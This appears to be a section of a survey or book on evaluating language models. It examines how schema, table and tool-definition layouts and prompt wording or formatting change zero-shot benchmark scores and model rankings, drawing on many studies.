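Le recommends that researchers report prompts, schemas, field names, decoding software and parsing rules together. For a zero-shot test, researchers should include the exact text of the schema, including its descriptions and field order, and state whether the prompt and the decoder used the same version. If a provider's service reorders the fields or rewrites the schema before the model sees it, the tester's schema is not the full instruction the model received, but a few raw outputs will at least show the order in which the model wrote its answer.

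## How the layout of databases, tables and tools changes results

A zero-shot prompt for a structured task often contains structured material, such as a database description, a table that holds the answer, or definitions of the tools the model may call. A tester can lay out this material in many ways. A fair comparison of models needs a layout that doesn't favour some of them, and one may not exist.

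### Databases

Suppose the museum keeps its lectures and rooms in a database, which stores days as three-letter abbreviations. The shortest useful layout lists the columns of each table:

```
lectures(id, speaker, day, price_eur, room_id)
rooms(id, name, seats)
```

SQL also has its own notation, the CREATE TABLE statement. It gives the type of each column and can state how tables are linked. The last line below, a foreign key, means that room_id in one table refers to id in the other:

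```
create table rooms (id int primary key, name text, seats int);
create table lectures (
  id int primary key, speaker text, day text,
  price_eur real, room_id int,
  foreign key (room_id) references rooms(id));
```

The tester can add the first few rows of each table, or a few different values from each column:

```
first 3 rows of lectures:          3 different values per column:
1  Osei   Thu  12  2               speaker: "Osei", "Lind", "Marsh"
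2  Lind   Thu  0   1               day: "Thu", "Tue", "Sat"
3  Marsh  Tue  12  2               price_eur: 12, 0, 5
```

A prompt with sample rows is still zero-shot, because the rows are data and not worked examples. A worked example would pair a question, such as "Which lectures are free?", with the correct query. Sample rows can still prevent mistakes. A model that has seen only the column names may look for lectures where the day is "Thursday" and find none, because the database stores "Thu".

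Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), in *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL*, measured how much each addition helps. They tested OpenAI's Codex and an early ChatGPT on 1,034 questions about 20 databases from Spider, a standard test of writing SQL, and changed only how the prompt laid out the database. They used three sample rows because Rajkumar and colleagues had found in 2022 that three worked best. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right result and the average prompt length in tokens.

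| Layout | Codex | Tokens | ChatGPT | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column list | 71.9 | 147 | 70.5 | 115 |
| CREATE TABLE | 73.1 | 356 | 71.7 | 254 |
| CREATE TABLE, 3 rows as INSERT statements | 71.9 | 1,013 | 71.8 | 872 |
| CREATE TABLE, first 3 rows | 74.1 | 770 | 72.1 | 674 |
| CREATE TABLE, 3 different values per column | 75.7 | 831 | 73.6 | 712 |

Moving from the column list to CREATE TABLE raised both models' scores by 1.2 points. Adding distinct values from each column raised Codex's score by another 2.6 points and ChatGPT's by 1.9, but more than doubled the prompt's length. Writing the same kind of data as INSERT statements, SQL's commands for adding rows, did not help.

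These prompts were in lower case with uniform spacing. Codex scored 69.0% with the column list before that clean-up, so changing only capitals and spaces gained 2.9 points, more than adding sample values did.

Worked examples made the models less sensitive to layout. With four question-and-query pairs from the same database, the gap between the best and worst ways of showing sample data fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 for Codex and from 1.8 to 0.2 for ChatGPT. The layout of the data therefore matters most in a zero-shot test. Including sample values still helped with 16 pairs, adding 1.3 points for Codex and 1.9 for ChatGPT.

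Both models are long out of date, but recent systems still put sample values in the prompt. *ZAS-SQL* (2026), a zero-shot method, adds descriptions and sample values to the CREATE TABLE statements, because those statements alone don't show what the columns mean or which values they hold. Another layout, M-Schema, puts the type and sample values next to each column name. *BASE-SQL* (2025) prints one entry as "(Academic Year:TEXT, Examples: [2014-2015])". *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes M-Schema as consistently stronger than CREATE TABLE or a flat column list, though its prompts include worked examples. These systems combine the layout with other techniques, so their overall scores don't show how much the layout contributes.

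### Eleven newer models and four notations

McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, presented the same 24-table database description in YAML, Markdown, JSON and TOON, a compact notation designed to use fewer tokens. The models searched files containing the description and then wrote SQL. A query counted as correct if its results overlapped at least 90% with the reference results. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the eleven models.

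| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 83 | 85 | 83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84 | 72 | 73 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 80 | 79 | 70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 71 | 51 | 63 |
| All eleven models | 75.4 | 74.9 | 72.3 | 72.3 |

Averaged over all the models, notation had no significant effect (p = 0.48), but there were large differences within models, which partly cancelled out. Llama 4 Maverick scored 20 points higher with Markdown than with JSON, while Haiku 4.5 scored 12 points higher with YAML than with Markdown. YAML was best for five models, Markdown for four and JSON for two. McMillan ran each condition once, so some of the gap between a model's best and worst notation is due to chance, though chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 20 points.

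McMillan concludes that open models are more sensitive to notation than models from the leading labs, whose reported gaps range from 1.6 to 5.4 points, excluding Haiku 4.5.

The models also had to find the right part of the description, so these scores measure searching as well as reading. Qwen3-32B scored 70.9% with the whole description in the prompt and 48.9% when it had to search the files. Putting the whole description in the prompt also narrowed the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one side and the five open models on the other, from about 20 points to about 9. How the models received the description affected the comparison more than its notation did on average.

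TOON files were about 25% smaller than the YAML files, but the models used 38% more tokens overall with TOON because of the extra searching. Some models were unfamiliar with TOON's keywords and kept trying search terms from other notations. In the worst case, Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches to find what took three with YAML.

### Filling in a form instead of writing a query

A developer can avoid the query language altogether by giving the model the fields of a JSON form, which a program then turns into a query. For the museum, the model might return this:

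```
{"table": "lectures", "day": "Thu", "return": "count"}
```

The program would convert the model's output to `select count(*) from lectures where day = 'Thu'`. The model only has to choose the values, and the program always gets the syntax right.

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared the two approaches for Joern, a tool that searches source code for patterns such as a path from user input to a database. Its query language is rare, so models have probably seen little of it in training. Four open models ran 20 tasks three times each, with up to three attempts per task if something failed. The table shows the percentage of correct results and the share of forms that were valid and ran.

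| Model | Query written directly | JSON form | Forms that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 55.0 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 35.0 | 53.3 |

The form raised the large models' scores by 15 and 25 points but the small models' by 5 points or less, and the small models often filled it in incorrectly. Dividing each small model's score by the share of its forms that ran gives 54% for Qwen and 66% for Llama, about as high as the large models' scores. The forms that ran may have been for easier tasks, but constrained decoding, which Narasimhan suggested but did not test, could plausibly recover some of the points lost to incorrect forms.

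For the larger Qwen model, nearly all of the gain came from tasks that involved tracing how data moves through a program. The model got 7 of 21 attempts at these tasks right when it wrote the query and 15 of 21 when it used the form, which has separate fields for where the data starts and ends. On the other tasks, the form added one correct answer in 39 attempts.

The comparison probably favours the form. Narasimhan wrote the conversion program to cover every task in the test, but real users would ask questions that the form can't express. The runs used temperature 0, so the three repeats add little information, and a 15-point gain amounts to about three tasks. The prompts also differed. The one for direct queries contained a syntax reference and worked examples from Joern's documentation, so that condition was not strictly zero-shot. The result is most relevant to rare query languages, and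 a form would probably help less with SQL, which is much more common.

Letting the model call analysis tools step by step did worse than either approach. The larger Qwen model scored 25.0% that way and used about eight times as many tokens as with the form.

### Tables

When the answer is in a table, the prompt has to contain the table itself. Two of the museum's lectures look like this in four common layouts:

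```
JSON      [{"speaker": "Osei", "day": "Thu", "price_eur": 12},
           {"speaker": "Lind", "day": "Thu", "price_eur": 0}]

CSV       speaker,day,price_eur
          Osei,Thu,12
          Lind,Thu,0

Markdown  | speaker | day | price_eur |
          |---|---|---|
          | Osei | Thu | 12 |
          | Lind | Thu | 0 |

HTML      <tr><th>speaker</th><th>day</th><th>price_eur</th></tr>
          <tr><td>Osei</td><td>Thu</td><td>12</td></tr>
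          <tr><td>Lind</td><td>Thu</td><td>0</td></tr>
```

JSON repeats every column name in every row, and HTML wraps every cell in tags. CSV and Markdown give the names once but, unlike HTML, cannot mark a cell that spans several columns.

*LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026) compares most of these layouts, but not JSON. It tests GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B on 4,356 questions about 1,089 artificial tables. It also includes LaTeX and LTEM, the paper's own extension of Markdown, which can mark merged cells.

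| Layout | Exact-match accuracy (%) | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | 80.8 | 149 |
| Markdown | 81.0 | 217 |
| LaTeX | 77.7 | 227 |
| LTEM | 81.3 | 228 |
| HTML | 81.2 | 392 |

CSV scored within half a point of HTML using well under half the tokens, although about 60% of the tables had merged cells or more complex structures. LaTeX was the exception, and the scorer could not read 2.67% of the answers about LaTeX tables, compared with 0.15% or less for the other layouts. Qwen3-235B did especially badly with LaTeX. The layout of the input can therefore cause parsing errors in the output.

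Kim and colleagues' choice of questions may have hidden some differences between layouts. A model wrote the questions and answers, and they kept only those on which two small models gave the same answer. This removes many bad questions, but also hard ones, where the layout might matter more. On HiTab, a set of real tables with nested headings, accuracy fell below 30%, and LaTeX came within 0.3 points of HTML and slightly beat LTEM.

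Layout mattered much more when models had to write tables than when they had to read them. The outputs' similarity to the reference tables averaged 0.913 for HTML, 0.618 for CSV and 0.549 for Markdown. Part of the gap arises because CSV and Markdown can't represent merged cells. HTML may also score higher because the measure compares text, and HTML's many repeated tags are easy to reproduce.

Other studies also find small differences in scores when models read tables in different formats. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), open models used 8–17% fewer tokens with Markdown than with HTML. Their accuracy with Markdown ranged from 0.7 points lower to 1.2 points higher on one set of questions, and from 0.5 points lower to 4.7 points higher on another. *JTON* (2026) proposes a compact notation that, like CSV, states the column names once. Across ten models, scores with this notation were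 0.3 points higher than with compact JSON, and it used 32% fewer tokens.

*TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON slightly beat Markdown and LaTeX. It did better on questions that require looking up a value and worse on calculations that follow an order across several rows. The suggested explanation is that JSON puts the column name beside each value, whereas in a long Markdown table the name may be hundreds of rows away. Repeating the names also puts more text between the numbers that a calculation needs.

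I think the evidence favours CSV or Markdown for reading simple tables, mainly because they use fewer tokens. HTML is the safer choice if merged cells carry meaning, and JSON may be worth its extra tokens for lookups in long tables.

### Two routes for tool calls

Here is part of the museum's calendar tool, as a JSON definition and as a Python function:

```
{"name": "add_event", "description": "Add a lecture to the calendar",
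 "parameters": {"type": "object", "properties": {
    "speaker": {"type": "string"}, "price_eur": {"type": "number"}}}}

def add_event(speaker: str, price_eur: float):
    """Add a lecture to the calendar"""
```

Patil and colleagues' Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which scores calls by comparing syntax trees, accepts two kinds of entries. In prompt-based entries, the tester puts the tool definitions in the prompt as text and parses the call from the model's reply. In entries that use built-in function calling, the provider's server does both (*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, 2026).

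The same model can score differently on the two routes, as GPT-4-1106-Preview did, but the ranking lists results from both together. In October 2026, the tracking site LLM Reference ranked Grok 4.1 Fast fifth with the built-in route and OpenAI's o3 seventh with the prompt route. The route can also depend on a default setting. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a zero-shot version of the test for another harness, treats a model as supporting the built-in route by default.

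Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the ranking, announced the ranking's fourth version in July 2025. The new version added tests of web search and memory, and a format-sensitivity test, which measures how a model performs when the prompt format changes but the task stays the same. The format results appear separately and don't count towards the overall score, so a model can rank highly even if it works well in only one format.

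Tests of this kind have to put the tool definitions in the prompt. Kutschka and Geiger (2026) point out in *Notation Matters* that providers' built-in interfaces lay out the definitions internally and return calls only as JSON, so a tester can't change the notation. They rewrote the tool definitions and tool results of four benchmarks, including the Berkeley one, in TOON and in TRON, a notation that states a repeated structure once. They tested five configurations of open models with 17 to 32 billion active parameters.

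On the leaderboard's hand-written questions, Mistral-Small-24B scored 89% when the tool definitions were in JSON and 53% when they were in TOON, although it wrote its calls in JSON both times. On a different tool benchmark, the same model gained 13 points with TOON and 17 with TRON. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the effect of TRON ranged from a 3-point gain to a 14-point loss, depending on the model. Kutschka and Geiger call TRON a drop-in replacement for JSON where many tools have similar definitions. I disagree, because few developers would accept a 14-point loss to save tokens.

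The models did worse still when they also had to write their calls in the new notation. On questions that need several calls at once, accuracy fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. Failed calls led to extra attempts, so some models used 8–11% more tokens than with JSON. The prompts included a sample of the required reply format, so the failures weren't caused by a missing description of it. Kutschka and Geiger suspect the cause is that the models saw far more tool calls in JSON during training.

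### Tools as Python functions

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested much newer models on 309 of the leaderboard's questions. They compared built-in JSON tool calling with a prompt that showed the tools as Python functions and let the model call them by writing a script. The second method changes both the layout of the tools and the form of the answer, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight of the 14 models. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 to 5.5 points.

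| Model | JSON, built-in route | Python functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 |

Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with Python, although most of the gains were within the margin of error. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, did much worse because they wrote a backslash and the letter n where the script needed a line break. The script then crashed and got no credit. A more forgiving parser could have repaired many of these scripts, so the losses are weak evidence of how well the models understood the tools.

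Patel and colleagues conclude that the better layout depends on a model's generation, but the release dates don't quite fit. GPT-5.4-mini had trouble with Python tools, while GPT-5, released seven months earlier, did not. GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026. A newer model won't necessarily handle Python tools well, so developers need to test the particular model.

### Rephrased requests and longer tool lists

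In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) had a model rephrase the requests in 200 of the leaderboard's questions without changing their meaning. Separately, they kept the original requests and added tools related to the correct tool, which raised the average number of tools from 2.7 to 5.6. The table gives the share of correct calls for five of the nine models.

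| Model | Original | Rephrased request | More tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.965 | 0.825 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.975 | 0.850 | 0.965 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.945 | 0.770 | 0.870 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.915 | 0.845 | 0.890 |
| o1-mini | 0.905 | 0.770 | 0.885 |

Rephrasing the requests lowered scores more, by 7 to 17.5 points across the nine models, but most of this drop comes from the scoring. One question asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the scorer accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". The rephrased request says "Miami,FL", so the models passed "Miami, FL" to the tool and the scorer marked them wrong. Between 70% and 90% of the errors involved a mismatched value like this. Some of those values may have been actual mistakes, but the drop still greatly overstates how much rewording affected the models' understanding.

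Adding tools lowered scores by only 1 to 7.5 points, but these errors were more often real mistakes. The models chose the wrong tool, made two calls instead of one, or filled in the wrong values. When asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, one model fetched the whole league table instead of using the tool that returns a single team's rank.

Similar tools may confuse models more than a long list does. When Patel and colleagues added unrelated tools until each prompt had 128, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on average with JSON and held steady with Python functions. Each model answered 31 questions per condition, so the results for individual models mean little. Small models have more trouble with long lists. According to *TSCG* (2026), which proposes a shorter notation for tools, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0 and 49% when given more than 15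 tools in JSON.

### Whether one layout can be fair to every model

Changing the layout can reverse the ranking of two models. In tests by Patel and colleagues, GPT-4o scored almost 10 points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol with JSON tools and almost 28 points lower with Python functions. In McMillan's tests, Haiku 4.5 scored 11 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 with the database in YAML and 8 points lower with it in Markdown.

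Giving every model the same layout favours models that saw that layout often in training. Developers can make a model less dependent on particular layouts by varying them in its training data. The training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, includes conversations in many randomly chosen layouts, with the list of tools in one of four styles. This was meant to keep any single template from becoming one of the most repeated patterns in the data.

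The built-in route uses the layout that each model's provider chose, which is reasonable for comparing products. But the tester can't see that layout, and the score also reflects the provider's software.

A tester could instead try several layouts and report each model's best score. Like tuning a prompt's wording, this requires labelled questions, and the best score partly reflects luck unless the tester chooses the layout on one set of questions and reports the score on another.

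For database queries and tables, a tester can decide what information to include, such as links between tables and sample values, and give it to every model. For tool calls, models differ too much for any single layout to represent them all. A ranking based on one layout therefore applies only to that layout, unless one model's lead over another is larger than the score changes that other layouts cause.

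## Whether one prompt is enough

The layout of the data is only one of the prompt choices that can change a score. The wording of the instructions, the punctuation and even the spacing can do it too. A tester who compares models therefore has to decide which prompt, or how many prompts, each model gets. There are three main policies:

- A fixed prompt: every model gets the same one.
- A tuned prompt: each model gets the prompt that works best for it.
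- A spread of prompts: every model gets many prompts, and the tester reports the average and the range.

The choice can decide which model wins. Suppose a tester tries three wordings of the museum prompt on three models, with these invented scores in per cent:

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84 | 80 | 79 | 84 | 81 |
| Q | 78 | 92 | 58 | 92 | 76 |
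| R | 88 | 70 | 73 | 88 | 77 |

Model R scores highest when wording 1 is the fixed prompt, but Q scores highest when each model gets its best wording. P has the highest average score across wordings and also scores highest when each model gets its worst wording.

### The argument for each policy

A fixed prompt takes little compute, because each model answers the test once, and it prevents the tester from favouring a model by choosing a prompt that suits it. It also shows how well a model handles an ordinary instruction that hasn't been tailored to it. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring rules for multiple-choice tests, uses fixed prompts based on those in Inspect for fairness, but acknowledges that other prompts could change the models' ranks.

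The case for tuning prompts before evaluation is that developers rarely keep the first prompt they write. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimization before Evaluation* that companies commonly optimize the prompt for the model they use, while evaluation software gives every model the same prompt. A developer choosing a model wants to know how well it will do with an optimized prompt.

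The spread of a model's scores across prompt wordings shows how reliable the model is. In the table above, Q scores 34 points lower with one wording than with its best, which the best score alone doesn't show. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, argues that users generally prefer the less sensitive of two models with similar benchmark scores. The argument is strongest when many people write their own prompts. A calendar program sends the same instructions every time and only the notices vary, so its developer needs to know the spread mainly before settling on a wording.

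### Formatting alone

The best-known evidence against relying on one prompt comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023; ICLR 2024). They changed the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, but not the meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

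That figure is the largest difference they found, and the tests were few-shot. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, the same study measured GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks with 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The typical effect of format was therefore much smaller than the largest difference, though still large enough to reorder models with similar scores.

Sclar and colleagues also found that how well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another. This is a more serious problem for a fixed prompt than the 76-point spread. If the same formats worked best for every model, a bad prompt would lower all the scores together and leave the ranking intact. Because the best formats differ between models, an arbitrary format helps some models and hurts others, which can change the ranking.

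Zero-shot tests with images show the same problem. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions about pictures from five datasets. They combined four ways of labelling the options (A, a, 1 or I), four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options into 48 formats. They also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for a position couldn't explain the results.

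In the worst case, on one dataset, a change of format moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-last place to first, a difference of almost 50 points. Rankings were more stable on two of the five datasets, where the same model stayed first in all 48 formats, though the models below it changed places.

Part of the cause is how tokenizers split text into tokens. A tokenizer may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A, which the model has to write as its answer, never appears in the prompt as its own token. Models with this problem often lost accuracy in the affected formats. Gemma-3, whose tokenizer always kept the letter separate, varied least in accuracy.

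Tests of larger models on one of the datasets, V\*Bench, show when a format can reverse a ranking:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest | Highest | Formats in which it beats the other size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4 | 72.7 | 81.7 | 7 of 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.5 | 78.9 | 81.5 | 41 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.4 | 0 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 70.1 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 48 of 48 |

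Each GPT-5.2 model's score varied by about four points across formats, but the two were ten points apart, so no format reversed their order. The two Qwen models were only three points apart on average, and the smaller one's score varied by nine points.

### Brittlebench

Much of this evidence comes from older or smaller models, but *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026; latest version October 2026) also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with six open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. The researchers made 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks and checked that the right answer stayed the same. A judge model rated 99.8% of 2,400 sampled questions as still containing all the information needed.

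The table shows the accuracy loss in points for four of the eight models in the zero-shot tests. Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change of its kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words: typos, dropped, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding: quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
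| Added text: a persona, an emotional appeal, an explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases written by GPT-4o | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Average of the four | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 11.5 |

The averages of 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 for GPT-5 are therefore averages of worst cases. The average loss across the published results for all 15 changes is about 1.5 points for Opus and 4.1 for GPT-5.

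Many of the changes have little to do with format. The largest losses for both commercial models came from damaged words, and the typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of an error. Few developers would send a prompt with that many errors, though their users might. Padding is closer to what Sclar and colleagues tested, and it barely affected the two commercial models. Opus gained a point or more when the prompt had extra spaces or line breaks around it. Romanou and colleagues conclude that leading models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones, which their results support for typos but not for padding.

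The paper also reports that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This counts any change of order, including a swap between two neighbours. With six models, one such swap lowers the rank correlation (Spearman's, where 1 means identical rankings) only from 1 to 0.94. In the zero-shot tests, the average correlation ranged from 0.63 for line breaks around the prompt to 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, with paraphrases between 0.84 and 0.89. The rankings were usually more stable when the prompt contained worked examples, so the choice of prompt is more likely to affect the ranking in zero-shot comparisons.

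The effects were much larger on two benchmarks where the model writes its own answer. Damaged words cut Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied broken words such as "numbe r" into their code, which then no longer ran. Structured tasks share this weakness. If the museum's notice spelled the speaker's name "Am a Osei", a model that copied the error would fail an exact match.

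On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 65.1% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% with the original prompts. Padding reversed the ranking, with scores of 20.5% and 49.2%. But Qwen3-32B's original score is suspiciously low, because the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.9% in freeform text on the same benchmark in Verma's test. The harness's standard settings or parser probably lowered Qwen3-32B's score by many points even with the original prompts.

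### Splitting the variance

An average score can stay the same while a model's individual answers change. To measure this, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

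The first term is large when the model gets some questions right and others wrong regardless of the prompt. The second is large when changing the prompt changes whether the model gets the same question right. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

Take four questions and two prompts:

| Question | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
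| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

1. Both prompts score 50%, and four of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. The question averages are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and their variance is 0.125.
3. The variance between prompts, averaged over the four questions, is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125.
4. The brittleness score is 0.125/0.25, or 50%.

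The choice of prompt changed the result on half of the questions, but a tester who looked only at the two scores would conclude that it made no difference.

In Brittlebench, prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and for more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares warrant caution.

Random variation can produce the same table. If the tester had run one prompt twice, the results for questions 3 and 4 might have differed by chance, and the formula would still assign half of the variance to "prompts". Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they call their figure an upper bound on the effect of the prompts. Separating the effect of the prompts from random variation would require running each prompt several times and adding a third term for the variation between runs.

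The share can also be large when few answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two prompts. It gets 98 right both times, one right only with the first prompt and one right only with the second. Its accuracy is 99% with either prompt, but its brittleness score is again about 50%, because the variation between prompts on those two questions is half of a very small total variance. A high share therefore doesn't mean that a strong model's score will move much. Romanou and colleagues found that prompts account for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, which they attribute to many models having reached similar levels on those tests.

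### A benchmark whose ranking mostly held

A German benchmark found a much smaller role for the prompt. In June 2026, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, compared 39 models on work that public offices do, such as summarizing documents. To test their own ranking, they had 15 of the models summarize 850 EU legal documents with three prompts: a generic one, the benchmark's normal one, and a specific one that asked for four named sections. (The paper prints the generic prompt as "Translate the following text". This is probably a slip, since models that translated the documents would have scored far lower.)

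Each summary's score, between 0 and 1, was the average of three measures, two of similarity to a reference and one of factual correctness. The median model scored 0.034 higher with its best prompt than with its worst, which is about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

Individual models still moved by up to seven places. Most of these moves were in the middle of the ranking, where a score difference of 0.01 or 0.02 was worth several places. The average rank agreement (Kendall's tau) was 0.68, which means that changing the prompt reversed on average about 17 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart with all three prompts, and Dalerci and colleagues advise readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers.

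The more specific prompts also raised nearly everyone's score, and an effect that all models share leaves their order intact.

Summarization is probably an easier test of stability than structured tasks, although Dalerci and colleagues consider it a tough one because models can respond in so many ways. They score summaries by similarity, so a clumsy one still earns partial credit, whereas strict scoring can turn a small change in wording into a large change in score.

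In an extreme example, *Augur* (2026) describes a system that predicts reactions to product and policy changes. Its models have to return one of five permitted decisions. With the system's usual prompt, a Qwen3-32B model trained for the task got 73% right. With a generic prompt it got 0%, because it answered with decisions that weren't on the list, such as "rollback". The test had only 11 cases, but a fall from eight correct answers to zero is unlikely to be chance. Someone who tested only the generic prompt would have mistaken a failure to follow the schema for poor judgement.

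*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) finds the same link on a larger scale. It covers 140,000 outputs from four models on seven kinds of task, with five wordings of the format request. The models differed sharply in how sensitive they were to the wording, and the differences in accuracy largely followed the parse rate.

### Tuning the prompt for each model

Sadjoli and colleagues tested how much tuning the prompt changes a ranking of models. They used five unnamed models from 2024 and eight datasets, two of which were structured tasks (writing database queries and extracting data from delivery notes as JSON). For each model and dataset, GPT-4o criticized and rewrote the instructions over eight rounds, using at most 15 labelled examples per round. The software kept a new version only if it scored higher on up to 100 further examples. The method added no worked examples to the prompt.

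The rankings before and after tuning had little in common:

| Dataset | Kendall's tau, before and after tuning |
|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.00 |
| Delivery notes to JSON | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | 0.11 |
| MMLU | 0.40 |
| Sorting requests to an assistant | 0.95 |
| Average of all eight datasets | 0.23 |

A tau of 0 for five models means that tuning reversed the order of five of the ten pairs. On the delivery notes, tuning reversed three pairs. One model had been returning empty values on those notes, and a tuned prompt corrected them.

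Sadjoli and colleagues ran the tuning only once per model and dataset, so their study can't show how much of this reordering would happen again. Some models got worse after tuning. With only five models, each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2, and pairs reverse easily when their scores are close. They also didn't test models that reason before answering.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared six models, including the reasoning model o3-mini, on seven benchmarks. Giving each model its best-performing prompt raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. o3-mini gained less from better prompts than the other models did. It was still the best model overall, with its average rank slipping only from 1.29 to 1.57, so the ranking changed mainly among the models below it.

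### Choosing prompts that win

A policy that gives each model its best prompt depends on everyone searching equally hard for good prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured the effect of unequal searching. They studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search or compare texts by meaning. Some of these models take an instruction with each text, and the public leaderboard, MTEB, lets developers supply their own.

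Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran six small embedding models on 11 tasks with about 40 plausible instructions per task, then ranked the models under different rules for choosing the instructions. When bge-large got its best instruction for each task and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When one model got its best instructions and all the others got their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last.

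The second rule is an upper limit, since no developer controls rivals' prompts on a public leaderboard, but it could describe a company's own comparison chart, where one party chooses every prompt. The first rule is closer to everyday practice and needs no bad intent. A developer follows it by trying several prompts and submitting the best one. The actual leaderboard is consistent with this, as most models had a reported score above the median of the scores from the plausible instructions.

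The tuned-prompt policy favors models whose scores vary more between prompts, even when everyone searches equally hard. If a model's scores over different prompts follow a bell curve, the best of 40 prompts lies on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose one model averages 75% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and another averages 70% with a standard deviation of 6. After 40 prompts each, their best scores would average about 79% and 83%. A developer who can test prompts and keep the best one may prefer the second model, provided that its score holds on new questions. For users who write their own prompts, the steadier first model is the better choice.

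### Models of late 2026

Few tests have tried many prompt wordings on the newest models. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) did so for creative writing. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, described an imaginary alien, and three judge models counted how many of ten features differed from those of animals on Earth. The researchers then reworded the request five times.

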